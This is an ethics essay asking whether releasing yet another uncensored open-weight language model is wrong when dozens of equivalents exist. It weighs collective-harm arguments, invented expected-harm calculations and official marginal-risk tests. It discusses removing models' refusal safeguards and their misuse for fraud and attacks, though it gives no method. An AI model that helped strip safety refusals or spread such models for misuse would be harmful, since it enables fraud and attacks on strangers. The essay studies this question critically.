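Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that is green when the next purchase will change nothing and yellow when it will trigger an order. Under a green light, the expected harm of buying a chicken is zero. He accepts the same conclusion for a customer who somehow knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day.

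Barry and Øverland base their main objection on this concession. The argument from expected harm gives people no reason to hold back once they know that the group has overshot the threshold. Tom is in this position when he knows that 50 other loads are already enough to drown Robinson. They add that overshooting is much more likely in some cases than in others. A butcher has a financial motive to keep his orders close to his sales, so the next threshold is never far away. Nobody keeps carbon emissions close to a threshold in this way, so they may go far beyond the amount needed to cause a given harm.

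Publishers of uncensored models also don't stop when there are enough to satisfy demand, and a surplus costs them almost nothing. They can see something like Kagan's light, because anyone can search Hugging Face for existing versions of a base model. For a two-year-old model with 39 uncensored versions, the light is green. For a new and stronger model with none, it is yellow, and the publisher can't defend the release by citing a 1-in-12,360 chance of making a difference, because it is very likely the release that makes an uncensored version available.

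The most obvious threshold is the point at which anyone who wants an uncensored model can get one. For ordinary tasks in a major language, the supply probably passed that point long ago, which favours the defence. Hedden's appeal to ignorance doesn't help the critic much here, because the publisher has good evidence about whether the threshold has been passed. Hedden accepts that we often don't think an act wrong when we know we are nowhere near a threshold. For example, it would be disastrous if nobody produced food, but any one of us may choose another job.

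A critic may ask what would happen if every publisher reasoned in this way. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, suggests that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's restraint is useless are equally reasons for thinking the group's is too. If everybody stopped uncensoring old models, the thousands already posted would remain, and anyone who wanted one could still get it. For old models, then, group restraint is as useless as individual restraint. Group restraint may be useful for base models that developers have yet to release, because a general halt could keep uncensored versions scarce even if one person's restraint could not.

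### A calculation with invented numbers

Norcross, who also defends the argument from expected harm, distinguishes knowing for certain that a purchase will make no difference from thinking it very probable. In the second case, the purchase still carries some expected harm, and so does another release if we are almost sure but not certain that the threshold has already been passed.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the supply has already passed the threshold. If it hasn't, the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 7,640 releases, which would bring the 10a Labs total to 20,000. The next release then has a 0.01/7,640 chance of crossing it, or about 1.3 in a million. If crossing it would lead to 10,000 additional incidents, the expected harm of the release is about 0.013 incidents.

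That is one incident for every 76 such releases. If each incident cost its victim $5,000, the release would impose an expected loss of about $65 on strangers. A hobbyist who posts a model for fun might think that too much, while someone whose release did real good could reasonably accept it. One incident per 76 releases is also about five times the 0.0025 incidents a year that the fortieth version of an old model added in the earlier example. For a very redundant release, the remote chance of crossing a threshold could therefore matter more than the few misusers who would not have switched to another model.

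But none of these numbers comes from data. The table changes one guess at a time, starting from the first row.

| Chance that the threshold is already passed | Releases among which it may lie | Incidents at stake | Expected incidents per release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 7,640 | 10,000 | 0.013 |
| 99.99% | 7,640 | 10,000 | 0.00013 |
| 50% | 7,640 | 10,000 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
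| 99% | 7,640 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 |

The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest, though a reasonable person might make any of these guesses. I think 99% is too low for general access. Someone who searches for an uncensored model already finds more than they could ever try, and it is hard to see what the 12,361st would make possible. At 99.99%, the expected loss falls to 65 cents.

The calculation also leaves out Kagan's point about the fiftieth customer. If this publisher holds back, somebody else's release will soon take the total past the threshold. At the recent rate of about 338 originals a month, a new one appears roughly every two hours. So if the supply will eventually reach the threshold, withholding one model postpones the crossing by about two hours. If the 10,000 incidents are a yearly figure, about 2.5 would occur in that time, and a 1% chance of 2.5 incidents is an expected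 harm of 0.025 incidents.

This is close to the earlier 0.013, but the risk is different. In the first calculation, the publisher has a one-in-a-million chance of causing thousands of incidents, while in the second he has a 1% chance of causing two or three by making them possible slightly sooner. The second seems more realistic while the supply of models is growing. Oddly, it also implies that each publisher's expected harm falls as other people publish faster.

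### Thresholds that may lie ahead

General access is only one threshold. Others concern how people and institutions react to the supply of uncensored models, and a publisher knows much less about where those are.

The best evidence concerns hosts such as Hugging Face, which has removed a few models, including the uncensored GLM-5.3 advertised for attacks and some that journalists had reported to it. These removals suggest that the company reacts to publicity and provocative names, and there is no sign that it reacts to the number of models. It might one day decide to restrict uncensored models in general. A twentieth compressed copy with a dull name would contribute almost nothing to that decision, but a model that turned up in reports of a notorious crime might be enough to cause it.

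If a release did provoke a general restriction, it could reduce harm, because a broad restriction might achieve what single removals have not, as with the British blocks on piracy sites. But the restriction could also drive users to hosts with fewer rules, so the net effect is uncertain.

If crossing some thresholds reduces harm, one more release could even lower the expected total. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance of something that has never happened. After n trials without the event, the estimated chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 12,360 releases without a general ban, the chance that the next release triggers one would be about 1 in 12,400. If a ban prevented 10,000 incidents, the release would prevent 0.8 incidents in expectation, about 60 times as many as it adds in the first row of the table. This is a bad estimate because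 it treats the host as if it might react to any release at random. But the 99% is hardly better founded, so both sides should be wary of resting their case on such calculations.

A publisher whose release led to a ban could not take much credit for it. An arsonist whose fires lead a town to adopt a better fire code has still burned down houses, and the new code depended on other people recognising what he did as harmful.

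There is also some evidence that developers may stop releasing weights. Z.ai delayed posting GLM-5.3's weights because the model's capabilities posed a cybersecurity risk. Expecting even one good uncensored version gives a developer who worries about misuse a reason to withhold weights, and the developer of any popular model should already expect one. A thousand more uncensored versions of older models would therefore hardly change the decision. If developers did stop releasing weights, misusers would be left with ageing models, but so would researchers and everyone else who relies on open weights.

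The evidence is weaker for a change in what hobbyists regard as normal. The number of accounts that had produced an original rose sharply after the automated tool appeared. This could mean that publishing such models is becoming respectable and each new publisher encourages the next, but it could equally mean that the work became easy. Norms also tend to shift gradually. If a publisher's example persuades one other person in 50 to publish, his release has a small effect on norms whether or not a tipping point exists, and a larger one if he is well known.

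Moderators' capacity is a plausible threshold, though there is little evidence for it. Suppose that a host's staff can review 100 reported models a day. The first 100 reports only take up staff time, but each report after that leaves a model unreviewed. Harm therefore rises with each report past the threshold rather than jumping all at once, so a publisher can't excuse another release by saying that the threshold has already been passed. Hugging Face removed one uncensored version of GLM-5.3 while another stayed up on the same account, which might be a sign of overworked moderators or of a policy that depends on how people advertise a model.

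There is even less evidence about what would move legislators. A parliament may well act after a scandal, but it probably wouldn't act just because the number of repositories had passed 15,000. A law could reduce misuse, or it could mostly burden legitimate users while determined misusers kept the files they had already downloaded. A publisher can't sensibly estimate how likely his release is to prompt a law, or how likely that law is to do good.

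For all of these thresholds except perhaps moderators' capacity, the number of models seems to matter much less than which model it is, who publishes it and what somebody does with it. Some releases are therefore much more likely than others to tip a decision. A well-known publisher who releases a powerful model under an aggressive name may account for most of the risk, so dividing it equally among thousands of publishers would misstate it for nearly all of them.

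### Harm that grows a little with each act

Some harms have no obvious threshold. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. No single notch makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the last one he is in agony. If no turn makes the pain any worse, then no turn has even a small chance of doing so, and the chicken argument, which depends on such a chance, does not apply.

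Kagan answers that such cases don't exist, and Hedden gives a reason to agree with him about this one. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, and it plainly isn't. So at least one turn must make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which. He may judge two neighbouring settings to be the same when they differ slightly. Some people will reject the idea that pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to notice, but they then have to explain how a thousand turns that each add no pain can together cause agony.

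Climate change is the standard real-world example. Broome (2019) argues in *Against Denialism* that each person's emissions may do harm and "certainly do expected harm".

Most misuse of uncensored models is simpler than the torture or climate cases. Frauds, threats and harassment have separate victims, each of whom suffers a complete and noticeable harm. The total harm grows with each incident, and there is no threshold beyond which another fraud becomes harmless. It is uncertain, though, whether a release adds any incidents at all. When the fortieth version of an old model adds an expected 0.0025 incidents a year, there is a 1-in-400 chance each year that somebody loses savings she would otherwise have kept. A publisher who calls this negligible is judging how small a risk he may impose on a stranger, and that judgement needs its own defence.

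Fake reviews, spam and propaganda are more like the torturers' dial. One more fake review among 10,000 misleads hardly anyone, but enough of them make the genuine ones useless. If uncensored models let people produce such material more cheaply, the harm grows gradually, and probably more slowly once readers have stopped trusting anything they see. When there is already more than enough of this material, a late contributor can be partly excused, because there is less trust left to destroy.

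Other misuse has a real threshold. Flooding a website with traffic does little damage until the traffic exceeds what the servers can handle, and then the site fails for everybody. Fraud may have a similar threshold, because a fraud squad can investigate only so many cases. But the website's threshold is an amount of traffic, so an extra model matters only if it leads to extra attacks.

Breaking into well-defended software or cultivating a dangerous pathogen involves a different kind of threshold, which is how capable the model must be. Releasing more models below that threshold brings such an attack no closer, because many weak models don't add up to a capable one. Once a model reaches the threshold, every additional person who tries has some chance of succeeding. Kagan notes in a footnote that if each person has an independent chance of triggering the disaster, the size of the group is irrelevant.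 Suppose that each additional misuser has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing 100,000 deaths. That is an expected 0.01 deaths per misuser, however many others are trying, because one disaster doesn't rule out a second. The publisher can deny that his release adds expected harm only by showing that it adds no misusers, which depends on whether those people would otherwise have used another model equally capable of the task.

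## Whether an act can be wrong though it changes nothing

Suppose a publisher is right about all the facts disputed so far: without its model, every misuser would use an equally good one, the extra copy makes nothing easier to find, and the supply has already passed every threshold that matters. The publisher's argument then needs only premise 4, that an act is not wrong because of harm if it makes no one worse off. Philosophers have tested this claim with stories in which several people do something terrible together and each can say that he made no difference.

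### One bean from every bowl

Jonathan Glover told one of the best-known of these stories in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. Afterwards the bandits have doubts, so the next week they change their method. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village goes hungry as before.

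Glover answers that the harm divides among the bandits. Each bandit still eats 100 beans and does a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people. That adds up to one lost lunch, though the harm is harder to notice when it is spread over so many victims.

A publisher can make the bandits' mistake about a release that adds very little misuse, by considering the people affected one at a time. Suppose a release adds 0.25 frauds a year in a country of 50 million people. Each resident's annual risk rises by 1 in 200 million, which nobody would notice, but on average one more person loses her savings every four years.

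In the bandit story, each bandit leaves people slightly worse off, because every villager would keep a bean if he stayed at home. Premise 4 therefore doesn't apply to him, and the story doesn't show that a release can be wrong if it adds nothing at all. To test the premise, we need a case in which staying at home would change nothing.

### Two fatal bullets

Parfit describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant, each with a fatal bullet. If either had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the man, so neither gunman made him worse off. By premise 4, neither shot was wrong on account of harm.

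Someone who accepts the premise can still condemn both men for trying to kill. But the victim's complaint is surely that they killed him, not only that they tried. The difference matters for publishers. If only the intention makes the shots wrong, then most publishers have done nothing wrong, because few of them intend anyone to suffer.

Parfit's own explanation, in the version Nefsky quotes, is that an act can be wrong even if it does no harm by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This explanation does not depend on intentions. Parfit limits the set to the smallest group of acts such that, if none of them had occurred, the victim would have been better off. Without this limit, the set could include any unconnected act, such as, in Parfit's example, something Fred Astaire did.

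If 20 equivalent copies keep a model available, the smallest set of publishers who could have prevented this by holding back includes all 20, so the latest publisher belongs to it as fully as the first. In the lake case, by contrast, there are many smallest sets. 51 people shovel and 40 loads are enough to drown Robinson, so he would have lived if any 12 of them had stayed away. Everyone who shovelled, including Tom, belongs to some of these sets of 12.

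Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that this explanation rests on a mistake. He imagines that a journal rejects any paper that either of its two reviewers recommends rejecting, and that both recommended rejecting his. Neither reviewer made a difference, so Parfit would say that they harmed him together. But in the example, each reviewer would have recommended rejection even if the other had liked the paper. If they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper, so the pair made no difference either.

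The same is true of the 20 copies. The nearest alternative to a world with all 20 is a world with 19, where anyone can still download the model. A critic who says the publishers together made people worse off is imagining a world in which none of them published, although each would have published regardless of what the others did.

A defender of Parfit can answer that we should imagine the world in which neither man acts, because when we ask what would have happened without two unrelated events, we often mean without either of them. Petersson accepts that the question is usually ambiguous, but thinks the details of these cases settle it, because the whole difficulty comes from stipulating that each person would have acted regardless. The defender could instead give up the idea that harming someone must make a difference to that person. Then the pair can harm the victim, but perhaps each man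 separately can too, so there was no need to appeal to the pair.

The most promising answer is to stop using the word "harm". Petersson himself thinks an act can be wrong because it belongs to one of Parfit's sets, and that the agent can share responsibility for the result, even though neither the act nor the set harmed anyone. He suggests looking for the explanation in the process each act starts. Each bullet, for example, was on its way to kill a man regardless of the other bullet.

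If this is right, the publisher can keep premise 4, but it supports his case much less than he hoped. His release is not wrong *on account of harm*, because he has defined harm as making a difference, but it may be wrong for a closely related reason. Petersson only sketches that reason. The other arguments for the same conclusion try to say more about what it could be.

### Doing one's part

Parfit's principle also does not make clear why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the harmful set. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz answers that people join a collective act by intending to do their part in it. Nefsky recounts an example in which two friends go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket on a flower bed while the other fetches drinks from the car. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but the picnic was his too, so he owes the gardener something,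 perhaps an apology or a share of the cost of the damage.

Publishers probably do not form a group in this sense. 10a Labs observed no explicit coordination between the people who make uncensored models and the accounts that repackage them. Kutz doesn't require an agreement, but he requires people to see themselves as contributing to a shared end. A hobbyist who wants to see whether an automated tool works on his computer has no such end. When many people act separately in this way, Kutz calls the result an unstructured harm. Pollution from cars is a standard example.

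Some publishers share a goal. A person who posts models so that no company or government can ever take them away is contributing to a project that others recognise and join. On Kutz's view, he is answerable for the project's consequences, including those he didn't intend. He can hardly reply that his copy added nothing, since he posted it because he believed every copy helps.

The best objection is that someone can be answerable without having acted wrongly, as the friend at the car shows. Kutz's defender can reply that the friend had no reason to expect damage, whereas a publisher can foresee misuse. But Nefsky asks how somebody can intend to do his part in a project while believing that his act will do nothing for it. In a version of Parfit's thousand torturers that she discusses, each torturer receives $50 for turning the dial one notch. One who agrees only because his notch makes no difference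 probably intends to earn $50 at nobody's expense, not to take part in torture. Similarly, Kutz's account may not apply to a publisher who sincerely believes the negligible-difference defence, though it does apply to one who thinks he is changing the world.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren avoid this problem because their account doesn't depend on intentions. They think a person participates in a harm by adding to something that causes the harm once there is enough of it, as greenhouse gases cause climate change. If the stock of uncensored models causes harm in this way, everyone who adds a model participates in the harm, whether or not they coordinate with others.

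Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies with the example of a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Two starving hikers need food, and three passers-by have $5, $10 and a quarter respectively. The $5 and $10 together buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The quarter would add to the money in the machine, but Nefsky sees no moral reason to put it in, at least none that comes merely from taking part.

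Nefsky's example involving harm is closer to publishing a model. Villains are raising the water in a canal to drown a man who cannot swim, and you jump in to rescue him. Your body raises the water by an amount too small to affect him, so on the simple account you participate in the drowning. The account therefore implies that you have a reason to stay out, even if the chance of saving him outweighs it. She thinks you have no such reason, which seems correct.

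An unwanted fortieth version of an old model resembles the quarter because it adds to the number of models without helping anyone do anything. Wieland later revised the account so that the reason becomes stronger as the group becomes more certain to cause the harm. Publishers would then have the strongest reason to hold back when models are most plentiful and holding back achieves least. This is awkward if the theory is meant to explain how to prevent harm, though it might make sense if the theory is about what people should keep away from.

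### Complicity in degrees

A publisher can help a wrongdoer without acting together with him. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat this kind of complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acts, how much he contributes and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. On their account, a contribution need not turn out to be essential to count as complicity, as long as it could have been.

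This fits publishers better than Kutz's picnic does, since an accomplice and a wrongdoer can be strangers. It also distinguishes between releases that are equally redundant. Suppose two people post equivalent versions of GLM-5.3. One gives his a neutral name and warns users about misuse, while the other advertises his for ransomware. A criminal could replace either version within minutes, so the two releases make the same difference. But the second publisher is more complicit, because he knows more about what his users want and comes much closer to sharing their purpose.

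Redundancy lowers only one of the factors in complicity, the size of the contribution, but it may lower that almost to nothing. If 40 versions would serve equally well, it is hard to imagine a case where this one would have been essential, and most publishers don't share a criminal's purpose. Lepora and Goodin can still call the ordinary late publisher slightly complicit, but slight complicity in a fraud may not be much of a reproach, since people who sell phones are in the same position.

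They also accept that complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps partly controlled by people who had organised the killing. An agency that left would have stopped helping the killers, but it would also have abandoned hungry refugees, and another agency might have taken its place. An agency could reasonably stay and accept some complicity. A publisher whose model duplicates 40 others has a weaker justification, because legitimate users can already use those 40.

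### If everybody did the same

Many people would ask a publisher who releases one more uncensored model what would happen if everyone did that. Immanuel Kant turned a careful version of this question into a test. You state your maxim, the rule you are acting on, and ask whether you could will that everybody acted on it. The maxim fails if nobody could successfully act on it in such a world, or if willing that world conflicts with something else a rational agent must will.

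The answer depends on how the publisher states his maxim. If it is "remove the refusals from every new open-weight model and post the result," and everybody with the skill did this, developers who worry about misuse might stop releasing weights, and there would be nothing left to uncensor. The maxim would defeat itself, much as false promises would stop working if nobody believed promises. But this depends on how developers react, and they can already expect somebody to uncensor any popular model.

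The publisher will say that his maxim is the narrower one of posting an uncensored model only when equivalents already exist. A condition of this kind can save a maxim that would otherwise fail. Parfit pointed out in *On What Matters* (2011) that it would be a disaster if nobody had children, yet it isn't wrong to remain childless. People who choose not to have children rely on enough others having them. If their maxim is to remain childless only when enough others have children, everyone could follow it without causing the disaster.

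If everybody adopted this publisher's narrower maxim from now on, nobody would post the first uncensored version of any new model, so nobody could post the second. People could act on the maxim only with models that already exist. For new models, it therefore seems to fail Kant's test, because nobody could act on it if everybody adopted it.

The same reasoning would condemn someone who buys only second-hand clothes, because if everybody did so, there would soon be none to buy. Nobody thinks this makes the habit wrong, so failing the test in this way can't be enough to make an act wrong. It does show that the late publisher needs other people to follow a different rule from his own. This is harmless if their rule is harmless, but if it is "be the first to uncensor each new model", he depends on people whose conduct he may not be able to defend.

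### A fair share of restraint

Depending on others in this way may seem unfair. Garrett Cullity has argued that when a group ought to prevent some harm and some members are trying to, it is unfair for the rest to leave the work to them, whether or not any one person's effort is decisive.

Glover had already objected to this kind of argument. He imagined eight people with a car that six could push up a hill. If two of them sit and watch, the other six have to push harder, which is unfair. But when someone stays at home on election day, voting takes no more effort for the neighbours. Glover thought that resenting the non-voter reflected a dog-in-the-manger idea of justice, in which people begrudge someone a benefit that takes nothing from them.

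Nefsky thinks this misunderstands Cullity, whose complaint is that the neighbour doesn't do his fair share. Her own objection adds a man called Small to the group pushing the car. He has the muscles of a two-year-old, so his pushing doesn't make the car go faster or the work easier for the others. Pushing can't be his fair share of the work, because it does none of the work. He may owe the others something, but it should be something useful.

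A publisher who withholds a model gives up downloads, thanks and perhaps a reputation, though these losses are usually small. Suppose the 30 people best able to uncensor a powerful new model have all held back for a month, and then one of them posts it. He gets the attention the others gave up and makes their restraint useless. The charge that he acted unfairly is convincing, but so is the simpler charge that his release made a difference.

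When a two-year-old model already has 39 uncensored versions, hardly anybody is refraining from publishing them. Cullity accepts that no individual acts unfairly until others have begun to do what the group ought to do, so fairness gives the next publisher little reason to abstain. Young withheld five of his altered models, but posting another version of a different model doesn't take advantage of his restraint.

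### What holding back could achieve

Small's case is an example of a general challenge from Nefsky, who argues that if refraining really can't help, it is unclear how appeals to participation, fairness or universal laws could explain the point of it. She extends this argument to virtue and respect. Giving away water that will do nobody any good seems foolish rather than generous, and it is hard to see how an act treats a person as a mere means if it does nothing to him.

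The wish to express concern for victims does not explain why a publisher should withhold a model, because the publisher could express the same concern by posting the model with a statement deploring fraud. Nefsky makes this point about a rescue project, where a supporter might wear a T-shirt instead of giving water. If wearing the T-shirt is enough to express support, then the wish to express it does not explain why anyone should give water, which is the act that would prevent harm if enough people did it.

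Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help without making a difference. She observes that many people vote because they think a ballot does something for their candidate, even though they don't expect to decide the election, and she thinks they are right. In her standard example, which comes from Parfit, 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, too little to feel, but together the pints relieve their thirst.

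In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo argues that an act that could be part of the cause of a good outcome helps in the relevant way only while it is possible both that the outcome will occur and that it will fail to occur at least partly because too few people acted. She gives the example of a driver who adds money to a parking meter that somebody else has already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. A police officer later sees time on the meter and leaves the car alone. The driver's coins contributed to the time on the display, but adding them didn't help in the relevant way, because there was never a danger that too little money would lead to a ticket.

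For publishers, the good outcome is that people who would misuse some dangerous ability don't get it. Holding back helps if that outcome is still possible and could fail because too few people hold back. Both conditions hold for an obscure but capable model that only three people are likely to alter, so each of the three has a reason to abstain even if his choice is unlikely to be decisive. Scammers have long had the ability to generate ordinary scam e-mails in English, so abstaining now doesn't help keep it from them.

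Nefsky calls situations *open* when the outcome still depends on what people do and *closed* when it doesn't. She imagines a version of the desert case in which Bill Gates has installed a reliable machine that will fill the cart after everyone has decided. She has no clear intuition that anyone should still donate water. She thinks any remaining reason to donate must be weaker than in the open case, or of another kind.

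Most of the supply of uncensored models now looks closed, so Nefsky's account gives the models' publishers little or no reason to stop. But she insists that closed cases raise the separate question of why anyone should refuse to be a cause of harm that will happen anyway. Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who could take a job in weapons research. If he refuses, somebody with fewer scruples will take it. Many people think George still has a strong reason to refuse, and this reason can't be that refusing would prevent the weapons. Glover traced a similar thought to the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who accepted that lies might rule the world so long as they did not rule through him.

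George may be mistaken, especially if his family needs the money, and a critic might say that he cares more about keeping his hands clean than about the victims. A hobbyist publisher usually has much less to lose by not releasing a model. Even a modest reason not to supply wrongdoers may outweigh the pleasure of watching downloads rise. Nefsky doesn't develop a theory of this reason, but she thinks it exists in at least some closed cases. In a version of Parfit's torture example, she thinks that even the last of a thousand people has some moral reason not to turn the dial, although the full harm is already inevitable.

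Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky has found a reason to contribute even when the outcome is still open. He replaces the 9,999 other donors with a single machine that will release either all their water or none. Adding a pint now seems pointless, since everything depends on the machine, but the outcome is as uncertain as before. Nefsky could reply that only people's acts count, but then replacing the donors with 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to contribute as the person it replaced, would remove your reason to help. That seems arbitrary, because your pint would do the same thing whether the other pints came from people or machines.

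This is more realistic for publishers than for people carrying water, because somebody could write a script that uncensored and uploaded every new open-weight model without further human decisions. A human publisher's reason to hold back seems to depend on how likely his competitors are to publish, and it is hard to believe that it would also depend on whether they were people or scripts. The argument therefore again depends on the forecasts behind premise 2.

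Nefsky also weakens the duty, arguing that in cases of this kind it is *imperfect*, a term she borrows from Kant. A driver should avoid enough journeys over time, but needn't avoid any particular one. On that view, we can't tell from a single release whether a person has done his duty. Someone who posts one uncensored model in his life may have done nothing wrong, while the producer of 192 originals has used up much of the latitude the duty allows. The idea works poorly for exceptional models, however, because withholding several harmless models doesn't give anyone permission to release a dangerous one.

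### Making an outcome more secure

Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg try to find a reason for or against an act that neither changes the outcome nor seems likely to. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) argues that such an act can still bring an outcome closer to happening or move it further away. On this view, we have reason to make good outcomes more secure and to avoid making bad ones more secure.

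The security of an outcome depends on how much would have to be different for it not to occur. Suppose two engineers each press a button to shut down a failing reactor, when one press would have been enough. Neither engineer made a difference to whether the reactor shut down, but each made the shutdown more secure, because preventing it would have required both of them to act differently rather than just one.

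Publishing has the same structure, except that the outcome is bad. If 20 copies of a model are online, 20 publishers would have to withdraw theirs before it disappeared from public sites, and another copy raises that number to 21. The 21st publisher cannot say that his release does nothing, because it moves the model one step further from being unavailable. If Gunnemyr and Touborg are right, this gives him a reason against publishing that comes from the outcome itself, not only from his intentions or his association with the other publishers.

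But the view counts steps rather than probabilities, so the second copy of a model and the 101st each add one step, although the second can greatly improve the model's chance of surviving and the 101st hardly affects it. Gunnemyr and Touborg give an account of when a reason exists, not of how strong it is. That is reasonable for philosophers of action, but a publisher needs to know whether the reason outweighs anything. If thousands of people also have private copies they could post again, his release adds one step to a distance of thousands.

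The answer also depends on which alternatives we treat as open, a set Gunnemyr calls the possibility horizon. If we allow that all the other publishers might withdraw their models, the new copy makes the model's availability more secure. If we hold their choices fixed, the model will be available whatever happens, so the new copy adds no security. Gunnemyr thinks the wider view is often more accurate, though a publisher will naturally prefer the narrow one.

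Frank Hindriks raises two related objections, according to the listing on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work. He thinks the account is too flexible and that it gives the wrong answer when the other people involved firmly refuse to act differently. The theory's authors replied in 2024. The second objection matters a great deal here because many publishers see uncensored models as a cause and would not withdraw them if asked. A world in which they all withdrew their models may therefore be too remote to guide anyone's decision today. The account is more useful where hosts or publishers might change their minds.

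### The case for blaming nobody in particular

Some philosophers think we should give up the idea that all these theories try to defend, that when a group acts wrongly, some of its members must too. Frank Jackson has argued that a group can act wrongly although none of its members does. Suppose that every car on a crowded motorway is going too fast. Everyone would be safer if they all slowed down, but a driver who brakes alone may cause a crash. The drivers together are acting wrongly, but each of them is right to keep up with the traffic, so it would be a mistake to divide the group's fault among them.

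Fanciullo notes that Torbjörn Tännsjö takes a similar view. When people bring about a bad result that none of them could have improved alone, they may simply be in an unfortunate situation, like people who fail to coordinate. This explains why it is so hard to find the individual's mistake.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied this kind of scepticism to climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to take a petrol-hungry car for a drive on a sunny Sunday for fun. He tested a long list of moral principles, including rules about harm, virtue and universal laws, and found none that both condemned the drive and was defensible. He argued that governments still have a duty to act, because they can make a difference where a single driver can't, and that a citizen does more good by pressing them to act than by leaving the car at home.

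The sceptics have a strong case when it comes to uncensored models. A hobbyist who deletes the compressed copy of an old model he published achieves nothing, while a host could remove thousands of models and a legislature could change the rules for every host. Blaming the hobbyist may do damage if it distracts attention from the few organisations with real power. The sceptics also don't have to explain the point of a sacrifice that achieves nothing. Nefsky partly agrees, since she accepts that a particular Sunday drive is not wrong.

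The sceptics' case about Sunday drives does not transfer completely to AI models, because each fraud has its own victim and runs on a particular model, whereas nobody will ever suffer from one identifiable drive. The sceptics can answer that the fraudster had 39 other models. But that answer relies only on the availability of substitutes, and much of the appeal of their case came from the impossibility of tracing anyone's contribution.

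The other reason is that moving the duty to collectives still leaves individuals with some duties. If only a general rule would work, a publisher ought at least not to obstruct a good one, and ought to follow it once it exists. Someone who tells critics that only collective action could help, and tells legislators that such action would be futile because the models are already out, leaves nobody responsible. Both claims may be true, but he can't cite the sceptics for this view, because Sinnott-Armstrong assigns the responsibility to governments.

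### What people do when they are not decisive

People seem to behave differently when somebody else could bring about the same result. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants chose alone between taking money, which meant the experimenters would have a mouse killed, and giving up the money to save the mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one person in the group chose the money, eight mice died.

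Participants were significantly more likely to agree to the killing of mice when they decided in groups than when they decided alone. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the mice with a charity, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. They also asked participants how likely their own choice was to be decisive, and these beliefs explained much of the result.

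The design resembles publishing, because one willing person is enough to bring about the outcome. A participant who refuses saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If each of the seven has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all refuse is 1 in 128. The expected number of mice killed by agreeing is then 8/128, or about 0.06, compared with one for somebody who decides alone. A person who cares only about the number of dead mice therefore has much less reason to refuse in the group.

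But if he expects fewer than about 26% of the others to agree, his own agreement kills more than one mouse on average, because all eight mice can depend on it. So being in a group excuses him only if he expects a larger share to agree. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra killings reflect weaker morals or a reasonable response to having less influence.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied this excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). They compared how people behaved when another participant could take a selfish action if they declined it with how they behaved when no one else could. The possibility that someone else might step in made people more selfish only where no social norm clearly marked the action as immoral.

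Both experiments used small stakes and artificial choices. The participants hadn't built a reputation by publishing, and they didn't have to guess at harm done by strangers months later. Still, the second result suggests that the negligible-difference defence will influence conduct most among people who haven't decided whether releasing uncensored models is wrong. The communities where hobbyists share these models seem undecided, since their members see downloads and requests but not victims. If those communities came to disapprove of certain releases, such as models advertised for crime, the defence might lose much of its influence even if the supply of models stayed the same.

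## The same reasoning in official risk assessment

Governments and AI companies use reasoning similar to the negligible-difference defence when they judge how dangerous an open-weight release would be. They assess its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that this was the right way to assess openness. The official test has more steps than the one a publisher of uncensored models applies, though he may think they are the same. Experts also disagree about the step he relies on most, choosing what to compare a release with.

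### Six steps

The test for open models goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The group of 25 included staff of Meta and Hugging Face as well as academics. They thought that many studies had shown that a model could help with something harmful without showing that people couldn't already do it. Their test has six steps, which they illustrated with fake sexual images of real people:

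1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals or online groups who make images of acquaintances or celebrities.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, for example.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They let people with no skill make images of a specific person, and real victims had already come forward.
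5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. In this case it looked hard, because the models run on an ordinary laptop.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They concluded that open models added considerably to this risk but little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement, made in February 2024, is probably out of date given what GLM-5.3 can do. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete.

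A publisher who says that thousands of uncensored models already exist has addressed only part of the second step and none of the other five. Kapoor and colleagues thought that general image models had spread too far to contain, but that a crackdown on models tailored to make sexual images of real people was "feasible and warranted". So they did not treat the spread of a base model as an excuse for distributing altered versions. The parallel is only partial, because an uncensored language model has many more innocent uses than those image models.

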